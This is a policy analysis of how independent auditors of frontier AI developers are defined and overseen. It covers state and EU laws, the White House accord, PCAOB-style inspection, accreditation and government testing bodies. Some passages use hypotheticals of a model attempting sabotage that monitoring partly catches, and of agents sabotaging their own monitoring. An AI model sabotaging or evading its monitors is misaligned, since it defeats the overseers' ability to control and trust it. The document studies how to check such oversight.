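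The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and disclosure, not whether the model is safe. That section requires the developer to write and follow a framework covering ten listed topics, but the developer sets its own risk thresholds. Even an entirely independent auditor might therefore have to report that a company had complied with a weak framework.

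### California: rules for auditors

California has more detailed independence rules than Illinois but doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) makes it illegal from 1 January 2029 to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

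A registered auditor may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. It may not evaluate work that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. The auditor also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

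The ban on job talks would exclude an evaluator from a covered audit for discussing a job with the audited company, as a METR staff member did with Anthropic during METR's November assessment. But the ban ends when the person's part in the audit ends, so an auditor could begin negotiating a job days after signing the report.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter about money and later employment. It would have barred the auditor from having any financial interest in the client other than the audit fee, from accepting employment with the client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The final law dropped the cooling-off period after the audit and added the rules on employment talks and on auditors evaluating their own work.

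Some of these changes make the law harder to enforce. An auditing firm with $5,000 of its client's shares would have broken the earlier rule. Under the final one, someone must first decide whether $5,000 would reasonably be expected to affect the firm's judgement. But the final wording can cover ties that legislators did not think to list, perhaps including a close friendship. The law would have been stronger with both rules. As in Illinois, it is unclear whether a staff member's own shares count. The law defines an auditor as the person or business that carries out the assessment, and its specific rules for individual staff cover only employment.

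Licensed accountants satisfy California's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. This saves them from following two overlapping codes, but it leaves the state's Board of Accountancy to investigate their breaches. The agency can investigate other auditors after receiving a complaint. It can refer the case to the Attorney General and, after giving the offender notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem, remove them from the registry. Removal would stop the auditor from selling covered audits, whereas the Illinois Act has no penalties that fall on auditors.

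The second California law creates a voluntary status for assessors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has any operational or management dependence on the company it assesses and whether it reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. The applicant may charge reasonable market rates but may not accept payment that depends on its findings. It must also ensure that financial relationships "do not impact" its judgement, although nobody can observe whether they do.

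The agency still has to turn these points into thresholds. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers will know which tests are practical, but their employers would benefit from criteria that favour familiar and lenient assessors. The agency will need to resist proposals that only the industry wants.

The scheme is a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January, according to a press release from the California State Senate. Amendments of 24 August removed a proposed state AI commission and provisions for state-written safety standards from the bill. The software industry group BSA welcomed these amendments in a letter. BSA also argued that companies could use impact assessments and risk management without the problems of third-party audits, a position that would spare its members the cost of being audited.

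SB 813 gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, although it doesn't decide the case. A developer would want a court to find the audit credible, which is a reason to choose an assessor with some independence. But it would also want a favourable audit, and the law lets it choose the assessor.

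California's rules won't automatically fill the gaps in Illinois's. AB 1405 covers audits of compliance with "state law", which in a California statute presumably means California law. A firm could therefore audit a developer for Illinois without complying with California's ban on reviewing its own work.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), or HB 797, requires the commission to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), the act took effect on 1 July. The act does not define independence or require an audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for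 third-party audits* describes it as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation, but the act requires the commission to study licensing only if it first recommends a framework. The coalition campaigns for AI transparency laws and advised legislators on audit proposals, so it has an interest in overstating the act's significance.

### Three European models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter calls for signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the public across the EU. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. It gives no percentage at which fees become financial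 dependence.

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough with respect to the risk in question. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable when only a few hundred people do this work. But a developer could make a search fail by offering unattractive terms, so the Code would be stronger if developers had to publish every call and their reasons for rejecting each applicant.

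The EU AI Act has stricter rules for notified bodies, the organisations that national authorities designate to check certain high-risk AI systems. Article 31 requires them to be independent of the system's maker, others with an economic interest in the system, and the maker's competitors. The body, its senior managers and its assessing staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, but the body may use an assessed system it needs for its own operations. The body also may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. National authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

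These bodies are a template for frontier auditing, but their work does not yet cover general-purpose models as such. They mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside checks, such as certain medical devices. Makers of most other high-risk systems, including those for hiring, may assess their own systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

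Article 37 of the EU Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for annual audits of how they handle matters such as illegal content and risks to elections. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters audited, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept fees that depend on the result. The accompanying 2023 audit regulation requires the company to verify that an auditor meets these conditions before hiring it.

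The ban on related services is easier to check than the Code's wording on dependence, because contracts and invoices have dates, but it doesn't limit unrelated work. For example, EY audited Google's compliance with the Digital Services Act and also audits the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. EY may well have kept the two jobs separate, but a firm in that position could lose more than the fee for one audit if it annoys its client.

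### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a much looser, two-page accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the findings.

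The accord doesn't explain what makes the external auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it also doesn't define who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helped design the controls it later evaluates. AB 1405 would forbid that in a covered audit, but the accord does not.

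Desai has a commercial interest in the remedy she recommends, which is minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so both requirements could bring it work and keep out some of its competitors. This is a reason to examine her remedy carefully, but her criticism that the accord lacks a definition is sound, and anyone can check it by reading the two-page text.

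The companies have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each is to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027 and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditor may therefore start work a month before it has the standards it is supposed to apply. That could be useful if the auditor can criticise the draft, but if it helps to write the standards, it will later be reviewing its own work. No date has been set for finishing an audit.

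The accord's hiring deadline is easy to check if a company announces the auditor's name. The word "independent" can't be enforced, because the signatories didn't agree on what it means or set a penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". OpenAI counts its four embedded assessors towards the accord. They seem a reasonable choice, but the accord would not have prevented a much worse one.

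The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could eventually produce a definition of independence, but the companies that need auditors would write it. According to the accord, some of its measures may eventually belong in law. Until then, the accord is unlikely to replace an audit under the Illinois Act, which accepts a federal alternative only if that alternative requires independent audits under substantially equivalent or stricter rules.

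### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 puts an independence rule for AI audits into practice, though for hiring software rather than frontier models. An employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

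The city's rules describe an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit. That standard would be nearly impossible to enforce by itself, but the rules also list three disqualifying ties, which are much clearer. An auditor can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't have an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The wording on financial interests is more precise than Illinois's, though someone still has to decide when an indirect interest is material.

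In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). These low figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls within the legal definition, and an outsider can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that had no covered tool. The problem is the law's scope, so a stricter test of auditor independence would not have fixed it.

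Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares one group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, and 0.8 is a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Lenient auditors could explain the high ratios, but a simpler explanation is that employers with low ratios don't publish them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 receive ratios below 0.8. If those 30 stop using their tools or decide that the law doesn't cover them, the public will see only the 70 good results, even if every auditor was honest. Wright and colleagues also suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern.

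For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the audits. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and that auditors struggled to get the data they needed. They blame the law for not defining independent auditors clearly. The interviews are evidence that the definition caused confusion, but they can't show how often auditors with conflicts of interest softened their results. The difficulty getting data is a separate problem.

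In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city department had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints but received only two in about two years. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so few could have complained even if they knew about the law. The penalty for a first violation is at most $500, which would probably not deter a large employer.

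These three studies mostly found missing audits, unclear coverage and weak enforcement. They give only limited evidence about whether the independence rule improves the audits that are done. Illinois should avoid much of the confusion about coverage, because its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less to a company's discretion. The state must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a listed company with no published audit would be easy to notice.

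### The first Digital Services Act audits

The first audits under the Digital Services Act became public in late 2024. The European Commission names the platforms that must be audited, and most of them hired large accounting or consulting firms. Several of those auditors concluded that the companies paying them had failed to meet some of their duties.

This is encouraging but doesn't show that the reports were as strict as they should have been. Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, the Commission did not have a second team repeat a random sample of the audits, so nobody can calculate how many faults the auditors missed. The rule against related services may have helped, as might the auditors' reputations or the prospect that the Commission would investigate the same platform.

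The clearest weaknesses were in what the auditors measured. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce broad risks, such as those to elections and children, but does not give auditors a settled standard for how much reduction is enough. Auditors often had to rely on the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks. They sometimes gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, where readers would especially have wanted an independent opinion. Such gaps can appear even if the auditor has no conflict of interest, and frontier AI auditors will face them too when a developer writes its own safety framework.

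Enforcement is stronger than in New York. A platform whose audit opinion is not fully positive must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and give reasons for rejecting any of them. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, with confidential material removed. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that would be up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

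### Which wording could be enforced now

The definitions best meet the four-part test for an operational criterion when they name a specific tie, and they meet it least well when they describe the auditor's state of mind.

| Instrument | How it defines independence | Ties it bans | After a breach | Result of the four-part test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly through its bans | Financial interest either way; pay tied to results | Penalty on the developer | Passes for pay and direct shareholdings; other interests unclear |
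| California AB 1405 | No tie likely to impair independence, plus impartial judgement | Reviewing own work; job talks; some recent jobs | Removal from the registry | Passes for jobs and own work from 2029; the general test needs case-by-case rulings |
| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence; freedom from control | Pay tied to results | Suspension or loss of designation, once procedures exist | Fails until the agency writes criteria and procedures |
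| Virginia HB 797 | Not at all | None | None | Nothing to test |
| EU Code of Practice | No financial, operational or management dependence; freedom from control | The same dependence, without thresholds | No penalty for breaking the Code itself | Fails on threshold and direct consequence |
| EU AI Act | Independence from makers, competitors and others with an interest | Involvement in high-risk systems; conflicting consultancy | Loss of designation | Largely passes once authorities apply it |
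| Digital Services Act | No conflicts of interest, with specific conditions | Related services; pay tied to results; over ten years' service | Fine on the platform | Passes for the three listed ties |
| Local Law 144 | Capacity for impartial judgement, plus three exclusions | Work on the tool; employment; financial interests | Small penalty on the employer | Passes on paper for the exclusions; weak checking in practice |
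| White House accord | Not at all | None announced | None announced | Fails on everything except the hiring date |

Bans on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's results are among the easiest rules to enforce, because an official can find a violation by reading the contract. In Illinois, the Attorney General could treat an audit done under a contract with such terms as failing to meet the Act's requirements. The ban does not remove an auditor's incentive to please a client in the hope of repeat work.

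Direct shareholdings are also easy to check if officials can see the developer's share register. Illinois requires private developers to disclose owners with at least 5%, which would miss an auditor's smaller stake. For publicly traded companies, the threshold is 50%, so the disclosure would almost never reveal an auditor's stake.

Past employment and earlier work on a system also leave records. The word "material" in AB 1405 will cause some arguments, but courts and regulators often decide whether somebody's role was material. The phrase "reasonably be expected to impair" is harder to apply consistently. The agency could help by publishing examples that show whether, for instance, a 20% fee share, a spouse who works for the developer or free computing credits would disqualify an auditor. It can adopt regulations and additional professional standards without a new statute.

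Calls for "objective and impartial" judgement would be very hard to enforce as they stand. They may still help in an extreme case, such as one where emails showed an auditor agreeing to hide a fault.

Legislators could build a much stronger rule from existing wording. They could take the annual duty and the ban on financial interests in both directions from Illinois, independence from competitors from the AI Act, and the bans on reviewing one's own work and on job talks from AB 1405. From the Digital Services Act, they could take the ban on related services, which continues for a year after the audit. The AI Act also contains a limited precedent for taking the choice of assessor away from the company. When police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use certain biometric systems that need outside assessment, a public authority acts as the notified body.

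## Who checks the assessors

When an auditor and a developer break an independence rule together, both have reason to keep quiet. If the lead auditor discusses taking a job at the client's company halfway through an audit, perhaps three people know, and all of them would suffer if it came out. California's auditor registry will rely mostly on complaints, which are unlikely to reveal such cases.

An oversight body actively looks for breaches. It decides which assessors may do the work, inspects the files of finished assessments, repeats some of the tests, publishes its findings, and withdraws permission from assessors who fall short. Suppose an assessor reports that a developer's monitoring caught 950 of a model's 1,000 sabotage attempts. An inspector can compare the assessor's staff list with the developer's share register, check that the logs contain 1,000 attempts, and rerun 100 of them.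 If the monitoring catches only 80 of the 100, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the assessor has to account for the difference. The rerun takes a tenth of the original testing, provided the developer has kept the same versions of the model and the monitoring. As with the back-checks in Gujarat, assessors who expect such a check also have a reason to be honest in the first place.

### Accreditation

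Accreditation bodies already do part of this work in many industries. They check inspectors and certifiers against standards from ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations. Four of these standards are relevant to AI.

| Standard | Work it covers | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspecting products, installations, processes or services | In the 2012 edition, a fully independent ("Type A") inspector can't design, make, supply, own or use the items it inspects |
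| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifying management systems | No consultancy on management systems; normally a two-year gap after carrying out a client's internal audits |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, processes or services | No designing or making the certified product; people who did not evaluate it decide whether to certify it |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifying AI management systems | The rules of 17021-1, plus requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the time an audit takes |

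Inspectors and certifiers must also keep looking for threats to their own impartiality and record how they deal with them. When the accreditation body visits, its staff read those records along with contracts, personnel files and a sample of client files. They also watch the certifier's auditors at work on a client's premises. The accreditation body repeats its visits regularly and can suspend or withdraw accreditation if it finds serious failings. The bans on specific activities therefore largely pass the four-part test for an operational criterion.

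The financial safeguards are weaker. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats clients' fees as a potential threat to impartiality but still lets clients pay, and it sets no limit on the share of a certifier's income that can come from one client. Certifiers in turn pay the body that accredits them. In the United States they can choose between several, so they could shop for a lenient accreditor just as clients could shop for a lenient certifier. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which removes most of that choice.

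For frontier AI, the larger limitation is what the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42006 is for auditors who check whether an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate indicates, for example, that a company has made someone responsible for AI risks and reviews those risks regularly. A well-managed company can still build a dangerous model. An observer from an accreditation body can confirm that the auditor asked about the risk reviews, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often a model may attempt sabotage.

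### The accounting oversight board

Financial auditing has a more powerful overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after the American energy company Enron hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services, which brought in slightly more than the audit did in 2000. Large accounting firms reviewed one another's work at the time, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review within weeks of Enron's collapse. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. It gets most of its income from compulsory fees on audited companies and broker-dealers, not from the audit firms it inspects.

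The PCAOB annually inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* explains that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random. Most attention goes to the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

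Inspectors also criticise firms' systems of quality control. The PCAOB keeps those criticisms private for a year and releases them only if the firm fails to fix the problem, as the PCAOB (2026) did with parts of two earlier reports in September. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it leaves their clients uninformed in the meantime.

The table's figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, except those for 2025, which come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of US-listed companies.

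| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, all firms | Deficient audits, Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

These rates depend on how good the audits are and how hard the inspectors look. If 30% of inspected audits have a serious fault and inspectors detect 85% of the faults, the published rate is about 26%. If the inspectors become less strict and detect only 27%, the rate falls to 8% even though no audit has improved. Changing which audits they select could have a similar effect.

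George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that something like this happened. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been 17% in 2025 if the trend since 2022 had continued. The most striking improvement was at Ernst & Young, where inspectors found 18 deficient audits out of 64 in 2024 and three out of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Kramer puts the odds of a change that large happening by chance at one in 6,000.

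Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report with the PCAOB's board, and can then ask the SEC to review the findings. Both procedures are secret. The board dated its reports on Deloitte and KPMG 21 May and its report on Ernst & Young 22 July. Kramer thinks the later date could mean that Ernst & Young had findings removed. He adds that the PCAOB's chairman, the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and that neither body has said whether these officials stayed out of the firm's case.

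Kramer admits all this is speculative, and some of the evidence points the other way. Jha reports large improvements at American firms outside the big networks, including a fall from 53% to 32% at the smaller ones, so any leniency was not limited to the most influential firms. But a generally more lenient inspectorate could produce the same pattern. In October the PCAOB published a staff report on the 2025 inspections, and its chairman said the board was still trying to identify what had produced the results. Until it does, the fall from 20% to 8% is poor evidence either that inspections work or that they have stopped working.

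### Does inspection improve audits?

Studies that don't rely on the PCAOB's own scores are more informative. Some countries refused to let its inspectors in, even though companies based in them had listed their shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with auditors working harder when somebody might inspect their work.

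*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that audit firms became more willing to criticise a client's controls after inspectors found more faults in internal control audits. The extra criticism was of clients whose accounts contained errors, so the auditors weren't simply criticising every client to protect themselves.

The evidence that inspection reports help buyers is weaker. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not seem to use the reports to judge the quality of auditors, and that the public knew less about firms' weaknesses than it had under the old peer reviews. Much of this is probably because criticisms of firms' quality control were kept secret. An overseer of AI assessors should therefore not expect customers to punish a bad assessor just because the overseer has published its deficiency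 rate.

Many audits are still faulty despite inspection. In 2025, inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The rate among foreign firms outside the global networks was 58%. Since inspectors concentrate on risky audits, the rates across all audits are probably lower. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that the findings were never meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The Center represents the audit industry, but this is a fair description of the limits of selective inspection.

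The PCAOB's greatest weakness may be its dependence on politicians. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, the board imposed $83 million in penalties on auditors under Erica Williams, who chaired it from January 2022 to July 2025. That was 76% of the total for its 23 years, which leaves only about $26 million under everyone else. After the SEC's new leadership forced Williams out, penalties for all of 2025 fell to about $17.6 million, half the previous year's total, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports. The House of Representatives had voted to abolish the board, but the Senate removed the provision. Canadian Accountant reports that the board's budget was cut by 9% and that it lost about 5% of its staff. Auditors' chance of a serious penalty probably changed over these years, even though the law that governs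 them barely did.

### A similar body for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set baseline standards, accredit assessors, inspect their work, and fine them or refer serious cases to the authorities. A government would approve the standards, giving them legal force. The body could pay its staff more than a government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for the same people.

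The proposal also includes protections against capture, meaning control of the overseer by those with an interest in its decisions. Several governments would share the power to appoint and dismiss board members, funding would come from several sources, and many members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. A president who wanted gentler inspections would then have to persuade other countries. This would have protected the PCAOB from some of what happened in 2025. However, an arrangement between governments would work only while the American government supported it, because the United States is home to most of the Western frontier developers and could refuse to recognise the body's decisions.

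An AI overseer would have to adapt the PCAOB's methods. If only six developers needed an annual audit, the overseer would have six audits to inspect each year, and a fall in the deficiency rate from two in six to one in six would mean almost nothing. It could inspect all six and publish its findings on each. It would also have to work faster. The PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the largest firms in August 2026, and a frontier developer may replace its main model more than once in that time.

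Finding inspectors would be difficult too. They would have to come largely from the few hundred people who now specialise in assessing frontier AI, so hiring them would reduce the assessors' own staff. Many would be inspecting former employers. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors, which could also supply inspectors who have never worked for a developer or an assessor.

The most serious gap is in technical criteria. A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit file with detailed standards on how much evidence a given type of account requires. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit. Without them, an inspector who thinks an assessor did too little testing can offer only a professional opinion, which the assessor can dispute with their own.

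Government institutes have begun to fill the gap with joint guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It would be easy to check whether evaluators follow some of its advice, such as writing down what they are measuring before they start, recording every change to a test and its effect on the results, and comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

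But the guidance covers only existing tests that a computer can score, and most of those measure what a model can do. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It also excludes the interpretation of results. Other documents give advice on some of these subjects, and the network may address them later. For now, an inspector could use the guidance to criticise the scoring of a biology test, but not to judge whether a developer had adequate evidence that its agents would not sabotage their own monitoring.

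Brundage and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that describes how much an audit relies on the developer's word. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the upper two levels aren't yet feasible. An inspector could check whether an auditor had claimed the right level by looking at what the auditor verified, even while experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

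An overseer could also begin with checks that need no new science, such as inspecting conflict-of-interest declarations, confirming that assessors ran the tests they reported, and giving two teams the same evidence to see whether they reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want donors, insurers, investors and AI companies to fund a watchdog that would do some of this before any legislature acts. The watchdog would have no power to compel anyone, and money from AI companies would raise doubts about its independence. It could still publicize an assessor's refusal to open its files, which customers might notice more readily than a deficiency rate.

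### Government assessors

If a government tested models itself, its officials would earn no fee from the developer, which would seem to reduce the need for layers of private oversight. But those officials would still answer to superiors, and recent events in the United States show why that matters.

Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have reportedly been answering informally to the White House. The Associated Press reported this in November, citing two former government officials, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Supporters said that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

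The White House didn't respond to the agency's specific questions. In a statement, it said that President Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and it promised "continued U.S. leadership". It didn't say who can change a CAISSI report. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a more direct explanation that a White House official had earlier given the news site The Information. The official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Three senior officials would move and report to the heads of two White House offices.

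The official's reason is plausible, and no public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders have nothing to examine. Congress began asking about this in August, before the planned move became public, so the move may not be why publication stopped. However, a Commerce official told Reuters that two White House officials had been invited to help run CAISSI about six months before October. The timing therefore doesn't settle whether the White House had anything to do with the halt in publication.

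The centre also has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more support. OpenAI may well want a competent tester, but an agency that needs a developer's help to secure its budget has some reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

In a separate American programme, an executive order of June 2026 gives the director of the National Security Agency authority over both the classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and the decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside experts able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the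 assessments while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres are allowed to take little outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which oversees the National Security Agency. They would probably catch technical errors but might hesitate to contradict their sponsor on a politically important model.

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money and staff than METR, but its legal position is not obviously stronger. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes investment in AI. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. They covered cooperation on security research and exploring uses of the companies' models in public services, but they were voluntary and not legally binding. The institute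 therefore depended on the companies' goodwill for early access, much as METR does, while its parent department hoped for their business and investment.

The institute's advantage over CAISSI comes mostly from its resources and from a government that has so far wanted it to succeed. Legislators in either country could provide firmer protection by giving the head of the institute a fixed term, setting the budget several years ahead, requiring publication of results within, say, 60 days, and granting a legal right of access to models. A court or a parliamentary committee could check each of these measures. They would not fully protect the institute, since the PCAOB was also established by law and had its own source of income, and the SEC still replaced its chair.

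### Who checks the checker?

Overseers also need oversight. The SEC supervises the PCAOB, Congress supervises the SEC, and Kramer now wants Congress to ask whether the SEC and PCAOB were too lenient with the largest firms. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international agreements. This resembles the peer review that failed to expose Andersen's problems, though national accreditation bodies compete much less than accounting firms do.

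Adding layers of oversight is less demanding if each layer has a simpler question to answer than the one before. An assessor has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, which few people can do. The assessor's inspector has to decide whether the assessor ran the tests it described and whether its staff own shares in the developer. A legislator or journalist checking the inspector may only need to know whether it published a report on every file by the deadline, which almost anyone can check. A bad judgement about the model can still pass through all these layers, because only the assessor evaluates the model.

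Having two teams assess the same system can test that judgement more directly. Suppose the teams search separately. One finds 12 serious faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first team has found six of the second's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60% of the total, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four probably remain. This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams trained in the same labs and overlook the same things, their lists will overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

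Repeating every assessment would be expensive, and the field has too few people to do it. An overseer could instead choose some assessments at random for a repeat after the first team has signed its report. If each assessment had a one-in-five chance of being repeated, the total cost would rise by roughly 20%, and no assessor could know which reports were safe to soften. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of repetition by a separate auditor with equivalent access. The second team would need that access from the start of its work, so developers would have to agree to it in the original contract.

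Publishing evidence lets outsiders check assessors without being appointed to do so. Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors record their questions, measures and success criteria before they see results, and keep enough documentation for another auditor to reproduce the work. If the plan is public, outsiders can notice when an assessor drops a test that went badly. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker listing each company's lead auditor and latest conclusions, and recommend that an audit lapse when a material change makes it out of date. Confidentiality limits how much outsiders can check, but a plan usually contains fewer secrets than the results do.

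Liability lets injured people sue an assessor when the oversight body fails to act. Its usefulness is limited here because assessors have far less money than developers, and Brundage and colleagues worry that fear of lawsuits could lead assessors to refuse the riskiest systems, where an assessment is most useful. Harsh reports also carry more legal risk than lenient ones. A developer whose share price falls after a harsh report knows whom to sue, while someone harmed by a model would struggle to prove that a lenient report had caused the harm. Courts could protect assessors who made an honest mistake while following a documented method, and hold liable those who invented results or hid a conflict of interest. An injured person would then need to prove only what the assessor did, and could start with the files that the oversight body had already inspected.
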